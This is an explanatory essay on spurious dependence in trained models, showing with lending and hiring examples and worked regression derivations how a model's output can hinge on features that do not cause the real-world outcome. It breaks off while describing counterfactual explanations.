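# Spurious Counterfactual Dependence in Trained Models: When What Changes a Model's Output Is Not a Cause in the World

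## Two sets of dependencies: in the model and in the world

A trained model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from past examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Each example pairs the features of a case, the recorded facts about it, with the target, the real outcome the model has to predict. After training, the model takes in the features of a new case and returns an output. Sometimes changing one feature in the input would change the output, even though changing that feature in the world would not change the target. Such a dependence is spurious. The problem has drawn particular attention in lending and hiring, where a person can lose a loan or a job over a feature that has no effect on how they would have repaid or worked.

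Suppose a lender trains a model on records of old loans, which show each borrower's income, debts and address at the time of application, and whether the borrower repaid. The lender uses the model to score new applicants, giving a higher score when repayment seems more likely. In the records, people from one district defaulted more often than people elsewhere with the same income and debts. Training leads the model to use whatever helps it predict repayment, whether or not it is a cause, so the model gives applicants from that district lower scores. Suppose also that living in the district does not cause anyone to default. An applicant from the district then scores just below the cut-off. The same application with an address outside the district would have passed, but living at that address would not have changed whether the applicant repaid.

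### Two causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. The lender's case needs two of them.

The model's graph has only three arrows, which run to the score from recorded income, recorded debt and recorded address. Anyone with access to the program can check this.

In the world's graph, arrows lead to repayment from what the borrower earns and owes, whether the job lasts, and whether relatives can help in a bad month. Address is also in this graph, but no arrow leads from it to repayment. Family wealth has an arrow to address because it affects where people can afford to live, and it also affects how well they get through a missed pay cheque. This shared cause is why address and repayment are correlated in the lender's records.

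The model's causal graph need not match the world's. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for the true features of an object and the values fed into the algorithm. The inputs cause the output, but this is a claim only about a technical system, and it leaves open how the true features relate to one another or to the target. In the world, causation may even run the other way. A borrower who falls behind on payments may move to a cheaper street, in which case trouble with repayment causes the address, even though the address still affects the score in the model.

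The applicant's record is part of both graphs. Editing the address on the form changes the score, but not where the applicant lives or whether they repay the loan. If the applicant actually moves, their home changes, and so do the record and the score by the next application. Whether moving also affects repayment depends on the world's graph, so we can't determine it from the program alone, even with full access.

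### Difference-makers and interventions

B counterfactually depends on A if B would have been different had A been different. A is then a difference-maker for B. In the lender's case, we always have to specify which B we mean, because address is a difference-maker for the score but, we are assuming, not for repayment.

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) takes as its guiding thought the line "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference". But not every counterfactual dependence is causal, and Lewis had to exclude some. For example, nobody can write "Larry" without writing "rr", yet writing one does not cause writing the other, because the two events are not distinct.

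A more important exclusion for lending is Lewis's bar on using backtracking conditionals, which reason from an effect back to its cause, to judge causal dependence. For example, one might reason that if an applicant had lived across the river, the family would have been wealthier, and the applicant would therefore have repaid. The first step goes from the address back to one of its causes, family wealth. Lewis instead held the past fixed until just before the supposed change, so family wealth stays the same, and so does repayment. An experienced loan officer uses roughly this backtracking reasoning to guess an applicant's background from an address, and the guess may be a good one, but it does not show that the address has any effect.

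Causal graphs impose the same discipline through interventions. An intervention sets one variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. On the graph, one deletes every arrow into the variable, fixes its value, and leaves all other arrows in place. A standard example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Air pressure both moves the dial and brings the storm, so a falling dial is a reason to expect bad weather unless someone has pushed it down with a finger. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(repaid | address = d) is the share of loans repaid among people who live in district d. P(repaid | do(address = d)) is the share that borrowers would repay if someone settled them in d regardless of wealth or anything else that normally decides where people live.

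Interventions in this strict sense are rare. The encyclopedia lists four conditions from the work of the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock: the intervention must be the only cause of the variable's value, must not affect the outcome except through the variable, must not be caused by anything that affects the outcome by another route, and must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. A housing programme that pays families to move fails the second condition if the money itself helps with the loan. A family's own decision to move fails the third if a better job prompted it.

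None of these difficulties arises with a model. Tschantz (2022) points out in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that one can rerun the program on any inputs. By contrast, finding out how many prisoners would be reconvicted if a parole board released them all would more or less require releasing them. This difference in difficulty largely explains why there are many findings about what models depend on but few about whether a matching causal relation exists in the world.

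Under Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y or its probability distribution while every other variable in V stays fixed at some value. For the program, V consists of the three inputs and the score. If switching to any other address, even an implausible one, changes the score while recorded income and debt stay fixed, then address is a direct cause of the score. For the borrower's life, V consists of family wealth, earnings, debts, address and repayment, and in the case as described so far, address is not a direct cause of repayment.

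Whether a feature is a direct cause of the target depends on which variables are in V. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which X affects Y only through M. Intervening on X changes Y, but once M is known, X adds nothing to the prediction of Y. Suppose the district has few jobs, so living there lowers earnings, and lower earnings lead to missed payments. With earnings in V, address is not a direct cause of repayment, but moving someone out of the district would still change whether they repay. A model's dependence on address would not be spurious there, because dependence is spurious only if changing the feature in the world has no effect on the target, direct or indirect.

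### Four cases

Raskutti and colleagues give one formal definition for when the score depends on a feature and another for when the target does. The model is a function f(a, r), where a is the address and r is all the other inputs. The score does not depend on address if some function g satisfies f(a, r) = g(r) for every a and r. Address has no effect on repayment Y if P(Y | do(address = a)) is the same for every a. The first condition involves only f and the second only borrowers, so all four combinations of the two conditions holding or failing are possible.

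| What the feature moves | Score changes if the input changes? | Repayment changes if the feature changes in the world? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and repayment | Yes | Yes | Existing debt |
| Score only | Yes | No | Address, as supposed above |
| Repayment only | No | Yes | Savings that the form does not ask about |
| Neither | No | No | Weekday of the application, in a model that ignores it |

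Spurious dependence is the score-only row.

The table shows only whether each dependence exists, not how strong it is or whether it varies between individuals. A feature can sit in the top row even if the model gives it ten times the weight that its real effect would justify. The causal condition also concerns a whole population. If a move across the river helped some borrowers and hurt as many others, the overall distribution of repayment would not shift, and address would fall in the score-only row even though it mattered a great deal to individuals. The model's dependence can vary between individuals too. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish a function that ignores a feature everywhere from one that ignores it only near a given input. A model might depend on address for applicants with short credit histories and for nobody else, so it can depend on address even if address did not affect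 a particular applicant's score.

So far we have only assumed that address belongs in the score-only row. The evidence is mixed. Financial distress in the United States is persistently low in the Upper Midwest and high in the Deep South. In *What Determines Consumer Financial Distress?*, Keys, Mahoney and Yang (2023) tested whether places cause this difference by following people who moved. If places do, movers should come to resemble their new neighbours. According to the working-paper version, the data were credit reports for a representative sample of 35 million people from 2000 to 2016. For defaults and debts in collection, movers converged only weakly on the rates of their new region, which points to personal characteristics such as financial literacy or attitude to risk. For personal bankruptcy, they found a sizable effect of place.

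A model's dependence on the same feature can therefore be spurious for one target and genuine for another. If a model marked applicants down for their region, that dependence would be mostly spurious if the model predicted default and partly genuine if it predicted bankruptcy. The evidence supports only "mostly" for default because convergence is weak but not zero, a region is much coarser than a street address, and people choosing to move is not strictly an intervention.

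The word "spurious" describes a poor fit between the model and its domain, the part of the world that the model is about. The dependence itself is real. Inside the program, the score depends on address just as it depends on income. Changing either input changes the score every time, and an applicant can be refused a loan as a result.

A spurious correlation can still give accurate predictions. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) starts from the usual statistical meaning of the term, a correlation that is not causal but comes from chance or from a third variable. Such a correlation can be stable. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so each predicts the other, but lighting up the sky would not raise the tide. Similarly, *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and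 colleagues, 2021) notes that the number of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe, but that changing the number of storks would not affect those rates.

Machine learning researchers often use "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang analysed 65 papers on spurious correlations and found that very few defined spuriousness in causal terms. They sorted the other uses into four groups: a correlation is called spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is not one a human would use, or does social harm. None of these is equivalent to the causal meaning. The lender's dependence on address might keep working on new applicants for years and still be spurious. A dependence on serious illness might be harmful without being spurious, because serious illness does reduce people's ability to repay. From here on, "spurious" has only the causal meaning.

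### Three errors

A complaint that a loan decision "rests on a spurious correlation" can refer to three different mistakes. The explanation of the decision may be wrong about the model. The model may rely on something that is not a cause of the target. Or a reader may read a true statement about the model as a statement about the world.

Janzing and colleagues show how an explanation can credit an input that the model does not use. Their example is a model with two yes-or-no inputs that returns the first unchanged, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the population, the two inputs always agree, and each equals 1 half of the time. They consider the output for a person with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and explain it with Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each feature with its average contribution as features enter the calculation in different orders. The method must fill in values for the features that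 have not yet entered. One option is to use values typical of people who share the known feature. Then x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so learning x₂ raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and each input receives a credit of 1/4. The other option is to draw the missing values from the whole population, regardless of the known feature. The second input then correctly receives zero. Janzing and colleagues favour this option because it corresponds to an intervention on the model's inputs.

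If x₁ stands for high income and x₂ for a wealthy district, the faulty explanation attributes the output to address, which the model ignores. Explanations can also miss features that the model uses. Integrated Gradients, another common method, adds up a feature's influence along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Raskutti and colleagues observe that positive and negative stretches of the path can cancel, giving the feature a score of zero even though the output depends on it.

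In a well-known medical case, the model itself was at fault. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Maps of the image regions that drove the output highlighted a metal token that technicians lay on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the token helped the models predict it. There is no reason to fault the maps, which led the researchers to a feature that plainly does not cause pneumonia. A better method of explanation would only have confirmed the finding.

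The reader can make this error even if neither the explanation nor the model is faulty. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares the counterfactuals of causal inference, which concern real outcomes, with those of explainable AI, which concern a model's outputs. Whether race affects the chance of an interview is a causal question. In explainable AI, a rejected candidate might learn that the prediction would have switched to "invite" if the résumé had mentioned Python and AI. That explanation can be entirely true, but adding the two words makes the candidate no better at the job. Shmueli and colleagues warn that correlations in training data need not reflect the causal structure of reality, and that explanations drawn from a predictive model can recommend changes that have no causal effect. An official at the lender would make the same mistake if they learned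 that address lowers scores and concluded that rehousing borrowers would reduce defaults.

Each error requires a different remedy. A better explanation method corrects a misreport, but it doesn't fix a model that relies on metal tokens, which has to be trained on other data or in another way. The official needs evidence about borrowers, and the only such evidence in the program is the correlations it learned from.

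The reader's error comes from confusing different kinds of causal understanding. An applicant who asks why the model returned "reject" and not "approve" wants to know which inputs caused that output. The applicant understands the output partially if they correctly identify some of its causes, and fully if they identify all of them and nothing else. (It is disputed whether counterfactual explanations, which state what changed inputs would have given another output, can provide even this kind of understanding.) An applicant can fully understand the output and still know nothing about the system that the model is about, here household finances, or about how the features affect one another in real life, as when a neighbourhood affects what its residents earn. They can also know nothing about which features they can control. An applicant's age, for example, may well have caused the rejection,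 but no applicant can become younger.

### Two senses of "proxy"

Address in the lender's records carries information about family wealth, which affects repayment, but address itself does not affect repayment. This makes address a proxy in the causal sense, meaning that it stands in for a cause of the target. Lawyers and regulators mostly use "proxy" to mean a feature that carries information about race, sex or another legally protected trait. Calling such a feature a "protected-group proxy" helps avoid confusing the two meanings.

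*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives two examples of proxies for protected groups. A lending algorithm that ignores race might reject applicants because they attended a particular high school, and a promotion algorithm that ignores sex might penalise employees who take more paternity leave. New York's Department of Financial Services requires insurers to show that the characteristics they use do not serve as a proxy for a protected class in a way that may lead to unfair or unlawful discrimination.

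Even the legal sense of "proxy" covers two different claims. Tschantz distinguishes "zip code is a proxy for race in lending" from "the credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first is about association, or how well one could guess race from zip code, while the second is about what the model does. A feature can be strongly associated with race and still play no part in the score. The association also varies with the population. Tschantz imagines one that is strong in the United States as a whole, absent in Georgia, and strong in Atlanta.

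A feature can be a proxy in the causal sense, a protected-group proxy, both, or neither. The metal token stood in for a hospital's rate of pneumonia and had nothing to do with anyone's race or sex. Income is a cause of repayment, so it is not a proxy in the causal sense, but where incomes differ between racial groups, it carries information about race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on the general point that criteria "genuinely relevant" to a decision can also be reliable proxies for membership of a class. The bank in that work trains a system on twenty years of loans, with no data on skin colour. The system uses postcode to predict default, and postcode may well be a proxy in both senses.

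Testing whether a feature is a proxy for a protected group is different from testing whether it causes the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues test whether a feature carries information about the protected trait beyond what the other features carry, without considering repayment. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a method for insurers that does involve the price. The insurer fits a statistical model of prices without the protected trait, fits it again with the trait included, and checks whether the estimated effect of a suspect variable shifts. A shift is evidence that the variable had been standing in for the trait. Neither test shows what would happen to a claim or a loan if somebody changed the suspect variable in the world. A lender could remove every protected-group proxy it found and still mark people down for features that do not affect repayment, and a model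 that depended only on true causes of repayment could still give one racial group lower scores than another.

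## Theory: why fitting data creates dependence on non-causes

Training can produce spurious dependence even if nobody makes a mistake. Fitting a model means searching for the function whose outputs are closest to the recorded outcomes. If closeness is measured by squared error, the best possible function returns E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among people whose features have the values x. The search does not use E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome if someone set the features to those values. Any feature that adds information about the target beyond what the other features provide will therefore affect the output, whether or not it is a cause.

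A non-cause can carry such information because it shares a cause with the target, is an effect of the target, or makes up for a badly measured cause. It can also do so because of how cases got into the data.

### Common causes and effects of the target

Address predicts repayment in the lender's records because family wealth affects both. Similarly, suppose an employer wants to predict which new hires will stay for two years. Conscientious people tend to apply well before the deadline and also tend to stay, so application date predicts staying, although making a late applicant apply earlier would not keep them in the job any longer.

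The graph here, date ← conscientiousness → staying, is called a fork. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) explains that the two ends of a fork are dependent but become independent once the middle variable is held fixed. If the employer could record conscientiousness accurately, the date would add nothing to the prediction. In practice the common cause is often missing from the data, so the model uses whatever carries information about it.

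A hidden common cause can also distort a model's dependence on a genuine cause. Reddy and colleagues simulated data from several environments, meaning different populations, places or periods. Within each environment the outcome rose with a feature X, but a hidden variable that differed between environments affected both X and the outcome. A linear regression on X alone predicted lower outcomes for higher values of X, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden variable improved the predictions. This helps explain why Nastl and Hardt found that, across 16 real datasets, models using every available feature predicted better than models restricted to likely causes, even in new environments.

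Effects of the target are often even better predictors. Suppose a lender builds its training file from the current state of old accounts, and the file includes the number of calls from debt collectors. Default leads to calls, so the number predicts default very well, but cancelling the calls would not make anyone repay. The lender would soon notice this, since new applicants have had no calls about a loan they do not yet have. The problem is harder to notice when the target is a present condition rather than a future event. For example, a recruiter might predict how good people are at their current jobs from the number of endorsements on their online profiles. Skilled people attract more endorsements, but buying endorsements would not make anyone better at their job.

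A model can depend on a non-cause even when the causes are recorded perfectly. Let C be a cause of the target, let Y = C + n be the target, and let E = Y + e be an effect of the target, where C, n and e are independent and each has variance 1. Without E, the best prediction of Y is C. With E, the best prediction is C/2 + E/2. The weight on C falls from 1 to 1/2 because E carries information about n, the part of Y that C does not determine.

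### A badly measured cause

Suppose that repayment depends on an applicant's financial stability U, which no lender can observe directly. The lender has recorded income X₁ and a proxy X₂, say the price of the applicant's phone. Both reflect stability with some error:

Y = U + n, X₁ = U + e₁, X₂ = U + e₂

All the variables have mean zero, U has variance 1, and the errors are independent of U and of one another. Call the error variances s₁ and s₂. The model's score is w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the score and Y. At the minimum, the remaining error is uncorrelated with each feature, which gives two equations:

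w₁Var(X₁) + w₂Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov(X₁, Y)

w₁Cov(X₁, X₂) + w₂Var(X₂) = Cov(X₂, Y)

The only thing that X₁, X₂ and Y have in common is U, so every covariance equals 1. The variances are 1 + s₁ and 1 + s₂. The equations become

(1 + s₁)w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + (1 + s₂)w₂ = 1

and their solution is

w₁ = s₂ / (s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂), w₂ = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂).

If both error variances are 1, each feature gets a weight of 1/3. If we intervene on X₂ by giving an applicant a phone that raises it by 3 units, the score rises by 1, but repayment does not change, because no arrow runs from X₂ to Y and the applicant's stability is unchanged.

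Putting weight on the phone price improves the lender's predictions. Leaving aside n, which no feature can predict, the average squared error is 1/3 with both features and 1/2 with income alone.

Suppose the lender now checks payslips, which cuts s₁ to 0.25. The equations are 1.25w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so the weights become 2/3 and 1/6. The model's dependence on the phone has halved, although nothing about phones has changed. If the lender measured stability perfectly (s₁ = 0), the weights would be 1 and 0.

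Recorded income does not cause repayment in this example either, so changing the figure on the form would have no more effect on it than changing the phone. Both features are effects of stability, and when their error variances are equal, nothing in the data distinguishes them. If an applicant's actual stability rises by 1, expected repayment rises by 1, but the score rises by only 2/3 on average.

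Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, derived more general formulas. In their graph, a hidden variable z affects both x₁ and x₂, but only x₁ affects y:

x₁ = bz + u₁, x₂ = cz + u₂, y = ax₁ + u_y

If x₁ is measured perfectly, least squares gives it the weight a and gives x₂ zero. If the record of x₁ has an error of variance s, the non-cause gets the weight

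β₂ = abc·s·V_z / [V_z(b²V₂ + c²V₁) + V₁V₂ + s(c²V_z + V₂)],

where V_z, V₁ and V₂ are the variances of z, u₁ and u₂. Setting a, b, c, V_z and V₂ to 1 and V₁ to 0 makes x₁ identical to z, which then plays the role of financial stability. The formula reduces to β₂ = s/(1 + 2s), and the weight on recorded x₁ is 1/(1 + 2s). These match the weights above: 1/3 and 1/3 for s = 1, and 1/6 and 2/3 for s = 0.25. As s grows without limit, the weight on the record of the cause falls to 0 and the weight on the proxy approaches 1/2.

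Noise in the proxy has the opposite effect. If both error variances start at 1 and the phone's rises to 4, the weights become 4/9 for income and 1/9 for the phone.

Kaushik and colleagues also analysed the case where x₁ is an effect of the target and x₂ is an effect of something correlated with the target. There x₂ gets some weight even without measurement error, as long as the target does not determine x₁ exactly. They were studying why training on counterfactually edited text helps text classifiers. Text has no measurement error in the ordinary sense, but a network trained on limited data represents the relevant words imperfectly, and they argue that this has a similar effect. They acknowledge that the step from a linear model to real text is speculative.

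### Selection into the data

A lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approved. Suppose half of all applicants have steady savings, half already have an account with the lender, and the two traits are independent. Loan officers approve anyone with at least one of these traits.

| Steady savings | Existing account | Share of applicants | Share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
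| Yes | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | No | 1/4 | 0 |

Among all applicants, the chance of having savings is 1/2 with or without an account. Among those approved, it is 1/2 for account holders and 1 for everyone else, since a person without an account needed savings to be approved. The correlation between the two traits therefore goes from 0 to −1/2. Approval is a collider, a variable that both traits affect, and selecting cases by the value of a collider can make its causes dependent.

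Suppose also that 90% of people with savings repay and 60% of people without savings do, and that having an account makes no difference to repayment. The loan officers asked about savings in person but didn't enter the answers in the file. Among approved borrowers, 75% of account holders repaid and 90% of the others did. A model trained on these records gives lower scores to applicants who have an account. If the lender had approved everyone, the repayment rate would have been 75% in both groups. When the correlation comes from a common cause, an effect or measurement error, the non-cause is informative about the people the model will score. Here selection created the correlation, so the score is too high for new applicants who have no account.

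Using a collider as a feature can also distort a model's estimated effects. In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, Pichler and Hartig (2023) simulated data for predicting lung cancer from smoking and diet, with lung volume as a collider. Including lung volume improved predictions on data like the training data but distorted the estimated effect of smoking.

### What the fitting method adds

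Suppose a non-cause is correlated with the true cause but carries no further information about the target once the cause is known. This rules out effects of the target. Ordinary least squares then gives the non-cause no weight on average, as long as the cause is in the data, well measured, and related to the target in the way the model assumes. Many widely used methods give it some weight even then. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, to stop the model from fitting noise. Suppose Y depends only on x₁ with a coefficient of 1, both features have variance 1, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. With λ = 0.1 and unlimited data, ridge regression gives x₁ a weight of 0.725 and x₂ a weight of 0.225. It splits the weight because two weights of 1/2 predict almost as well as a single weight of 1 on x₁, and their penalty is half as large.

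Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a general version of this. They replace the part of the input that determines the label, such as the boat in a photograph, with an unrelated one, such as a truck, but keep the blue background. They measure spurious dependence by how strongly the output still varies with the original label. This quantity is zero on average without a penalty but generally nonzero with one. The penalty that gives the most accurate predictions on new data from the same source lies in a range where spurious dependence is positive and increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy, as most do, will therefore keep some spurious dependence.

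Pichler and Hartig compared several methods on simulated data in which two features had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the outcome. They measured a model's dependence on a feature as the average slope of the model's output with respect to that feature. In random forests, which average many decision trees, much of the cause's effect "spilled over" to the non-cause. Each split in a tree can use only a random subset of the features, and when the cause is unavailable, the correlated non-cause takes its place. Elastic net (a penalised regression) and boosted trees showed less spillover. A neural network trained without any penalty showed almost none, but with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, it behaved much like the random forest and elastic net. The choice of algorithm can therefore affect how much a lender's model depends on address, even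 with the same records.

### The preference for simple features

The near-perfect result for neural networks came from a problem in which both features were equally easy to use. When one feature is simpler, networks tend to rely on it. In a 2020 experiment, Shah and colleagues joined pairs of small images. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), every network they trained used only the digit. Replacing the photograph did not change the output, and neither using larger networks nor combining several networks solved the problem. The same 2026 work found that networks' dominant internal components do pick up the photograph, so the photographs were not simply too hard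 to learn.

Networks may rely on a simpler feature even if it predicts less well. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that, for images in which texture matters most, networks relied on a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones had greater predictive power.

Researchers disagree about why networks favour simple solutions. One explanation is gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* describes a proof that, in small networks, the steps for a simple feature keep pushing in the same direction, while those for a complex feature fluctuate. But other ways of searching for parameters also favour simple solutions, which fits the "volume hypothesis" that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible parameters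 than complex ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that even networks with random, untrained weights compute mostly simple functions, which also suggests that gradient descent is not the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that training favours a wide margin, a large gap between the boundary separating the classes and the nearest examples. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that simple shortcuts can dominate a network's output even when the margin is controlled, so a preference for wide margins is not the only cause.

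Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from one feature to another. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The total length for a model p and N training examples is, apart from a constant,

L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A simple model has a small L, while an accurate one has a small D. The accurate model wins once

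N > (L_accurate − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_accurate).

If the accurate model takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 50,000 examples.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits that the network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The shape of the digit determined the label, its colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and a watermark, drawn from a set of random patterns, was a complex clue to the environment the image came from. With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data did not always help, because networks given still more data switched from shape to watermarks when the watermarks improved predictions enough. The theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set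 of features, but the networks in the experiment shifted gradually and used mixtures of features in between.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. The features in a lender's table of twenty columns probably differ less in complexity, although a single postcode is still simpler than a pattern spread across two years of bank statements. The simplest useful feature can also be a cause, in which case the preference for simplicity helps the lender.

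### Underspecification

In the example of income and phone price, the data determine the weights, and more records would only confirm that 1/3 and 1/3 are the best ones. In other cases the data do not determine the weights. Suppose that everyone with a high income in the lender's records lives in a wealthy district and nobody else does, so that X₁ = X₂ for every borrower. Then any weights with the same sum give the same predictions. One model might use only income (1, 0), another only the district (0, 1), and a third both equally (1/2, 1/2). Testing them on more records of the same kind cannot distinguish them. But if someone raises the district value by 1 and leaves income alone, the score rises by 0, 1 or 1/2 respectively.

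This is underspecification, where many models fit the data equally well but rely on different features. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that D'Amour and colleagues (2022) showed it is pervasive in machine learning, with models that perform equally well in training diverging on the data they are used on. Something other than fit must determine which model the developer gets, perhaps the random starting values, the order of the examples or a preference for simple features. Ridge regression would give (1/2, 1/2), for the same reason that it splits weights between correlated features.

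Exact ties are rare, but near-ties have much the same effect. For example, income and district might have a correlation of 0.99, with only income affecting repayment. If the unpredictable part of repayment has the same variance as income, a model that uses only the district can have an error 2% larger than one that uses income. A small sample may not reveal the difference.

Because of underspecification, an audit's finding about one trained model may not hold after the lender retrains it, even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Underspecification also lets the lender choose a model that ignores the district and is just as accurate on data of the same kind, whereas dropping the phone price in the earlier example made predictions worse.

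### Robust agents and causal models

Some systems do have to learn about causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that any agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions based on what it observes, which includes classifiers.

The environment is a causal graph with a probability for each value of each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and the outcome has a utility, a number measuring how good it is. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected utility and the best achievable. The changes are "local interventions", which apply a fixed rule to one variable's value, such as setting it to a constant, adding 5 to it, or switching yes and no. The changes also include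 mixtures, in which the intervention is picked at random.

If the agent's decisions are optimal under all of these changes, they can be used to reconstruct the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects utility, directly or indirectly. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal relations. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such changes.

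A lending example shows how the reconstruction recovers a causal effect from an agent's decisions. Suppose a lender gains 1 from a loan that is repaid and loses 4 from one that is not, so lending pays only if the chance of repayment exceeds 0.8. The agent sees no details of the applicant, but it is told that a change settles the applicant in district a with probability q and otherwise makes the applicant default. The overall chance of repayment is then q × P(repaid | do(address = a)). As q rises from 0, an optimal agent switches from refusing to lending when this chance reaches 0.8. If it switches at q = 0.90, P(repaid | do(address = a)) must be 0.8/0.90, or about 0.89. If it switches at q = 0.96 for district b, the corresponding probability is about 0.83, so address affects repayment. If it switches at the same q for every district, address has no effect.

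The theorem has several assumptions:

- The decision must not affect the variables on which utility depends. A model that only predicts repayment satisfies this, but a lender that sets interest rates does not, because a high rate can itself cause default.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, or else the agent could ignore it.
- The graph must include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them.
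- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how spread out the outcomes are but not their average.

The agent is also told which change has taken place. Richens and Everitt regard this as harmless, since coping with unannounced changes is harder and must require at least as much knowledge. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their own senses. It also objects to the phrase "world model", because the theorem shows that an outsider could work out a causal graph from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains or consults such a graph. This second objection seems right, and it limits what the theorem implies for anyone looking for a causal model inside a network.

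Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers new goals instead of new environments, and shows that an agent that reliably achieves goals with many steps must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the agent performs optimally on goals of up to 51 steps, the error in each of these probabilities is at most 0.1. None of these probabilities can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate results. Even the long-term agent need not know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, so handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling new environments.

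Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that regret be low on average, and allows agents that choose partly at random. One can recover the effects of interventions, but not counterfactuals about what would have happened in the same case under a different action. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that observe only their own history, so they must store in memory whatever they know about the environment.

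None of this shows that ordinary training produces a causal model. The theorem assumes an agent that is already robust, and a lender's model trained on one set of records may not be. Richens and Everitt say that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. Without further assumptions, data from a single distribution generally do not determine even the direction of causation between two variables. Selection is a separate problem, because a change in whom the lender approves is not naturally the kind of intervention the theorem covers.

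In the income and phone example, the lender's records may be unable to show whether phone price affects repayment, however many records there are. Suppose all the variables are normally distributed and n, the unpredictable part of repayment, has variance 1. Suppose also that in a second world, income and phone price have the same joint distribution as before, but each affects repayment directly: Y = X₁/3 + X₂/3 + m, where m is independent noise with variance 4/3. Every variance and covariance is the same as in the first world, so the lender's records would look the same. Least squares gives both variables a weight of 1/3 in both worlds, but raising X₂ by 3 units raises repayment by 1 in the second world and has no effect in the first. If phones were given out at random, the resulting records would distinguish the two worlds, because phone price would still predict repayment only in the second.

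## Conceptual arguments and experiments on readers of explanations

In both worlds just described, the lender could explain a rejection by telling the applicant that a more expensive phone would have raised the score above the cut-off. This is true in both worlds because the model is the same, but the phone affects repayment in only one. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much such a statement explains, even about the model. Experiments suggest that readers also draw conclusions about the world from it.

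### Searching for the nearest input that changes the output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their first example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant's annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. Inputs that an explanation does not mention stay the same.

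Whereas training searches for the weights that best fit the data, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and search over inputs. For a person with features x and a desired output y′, they look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises an input that misses the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the person's actual features. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The distance they recommend is

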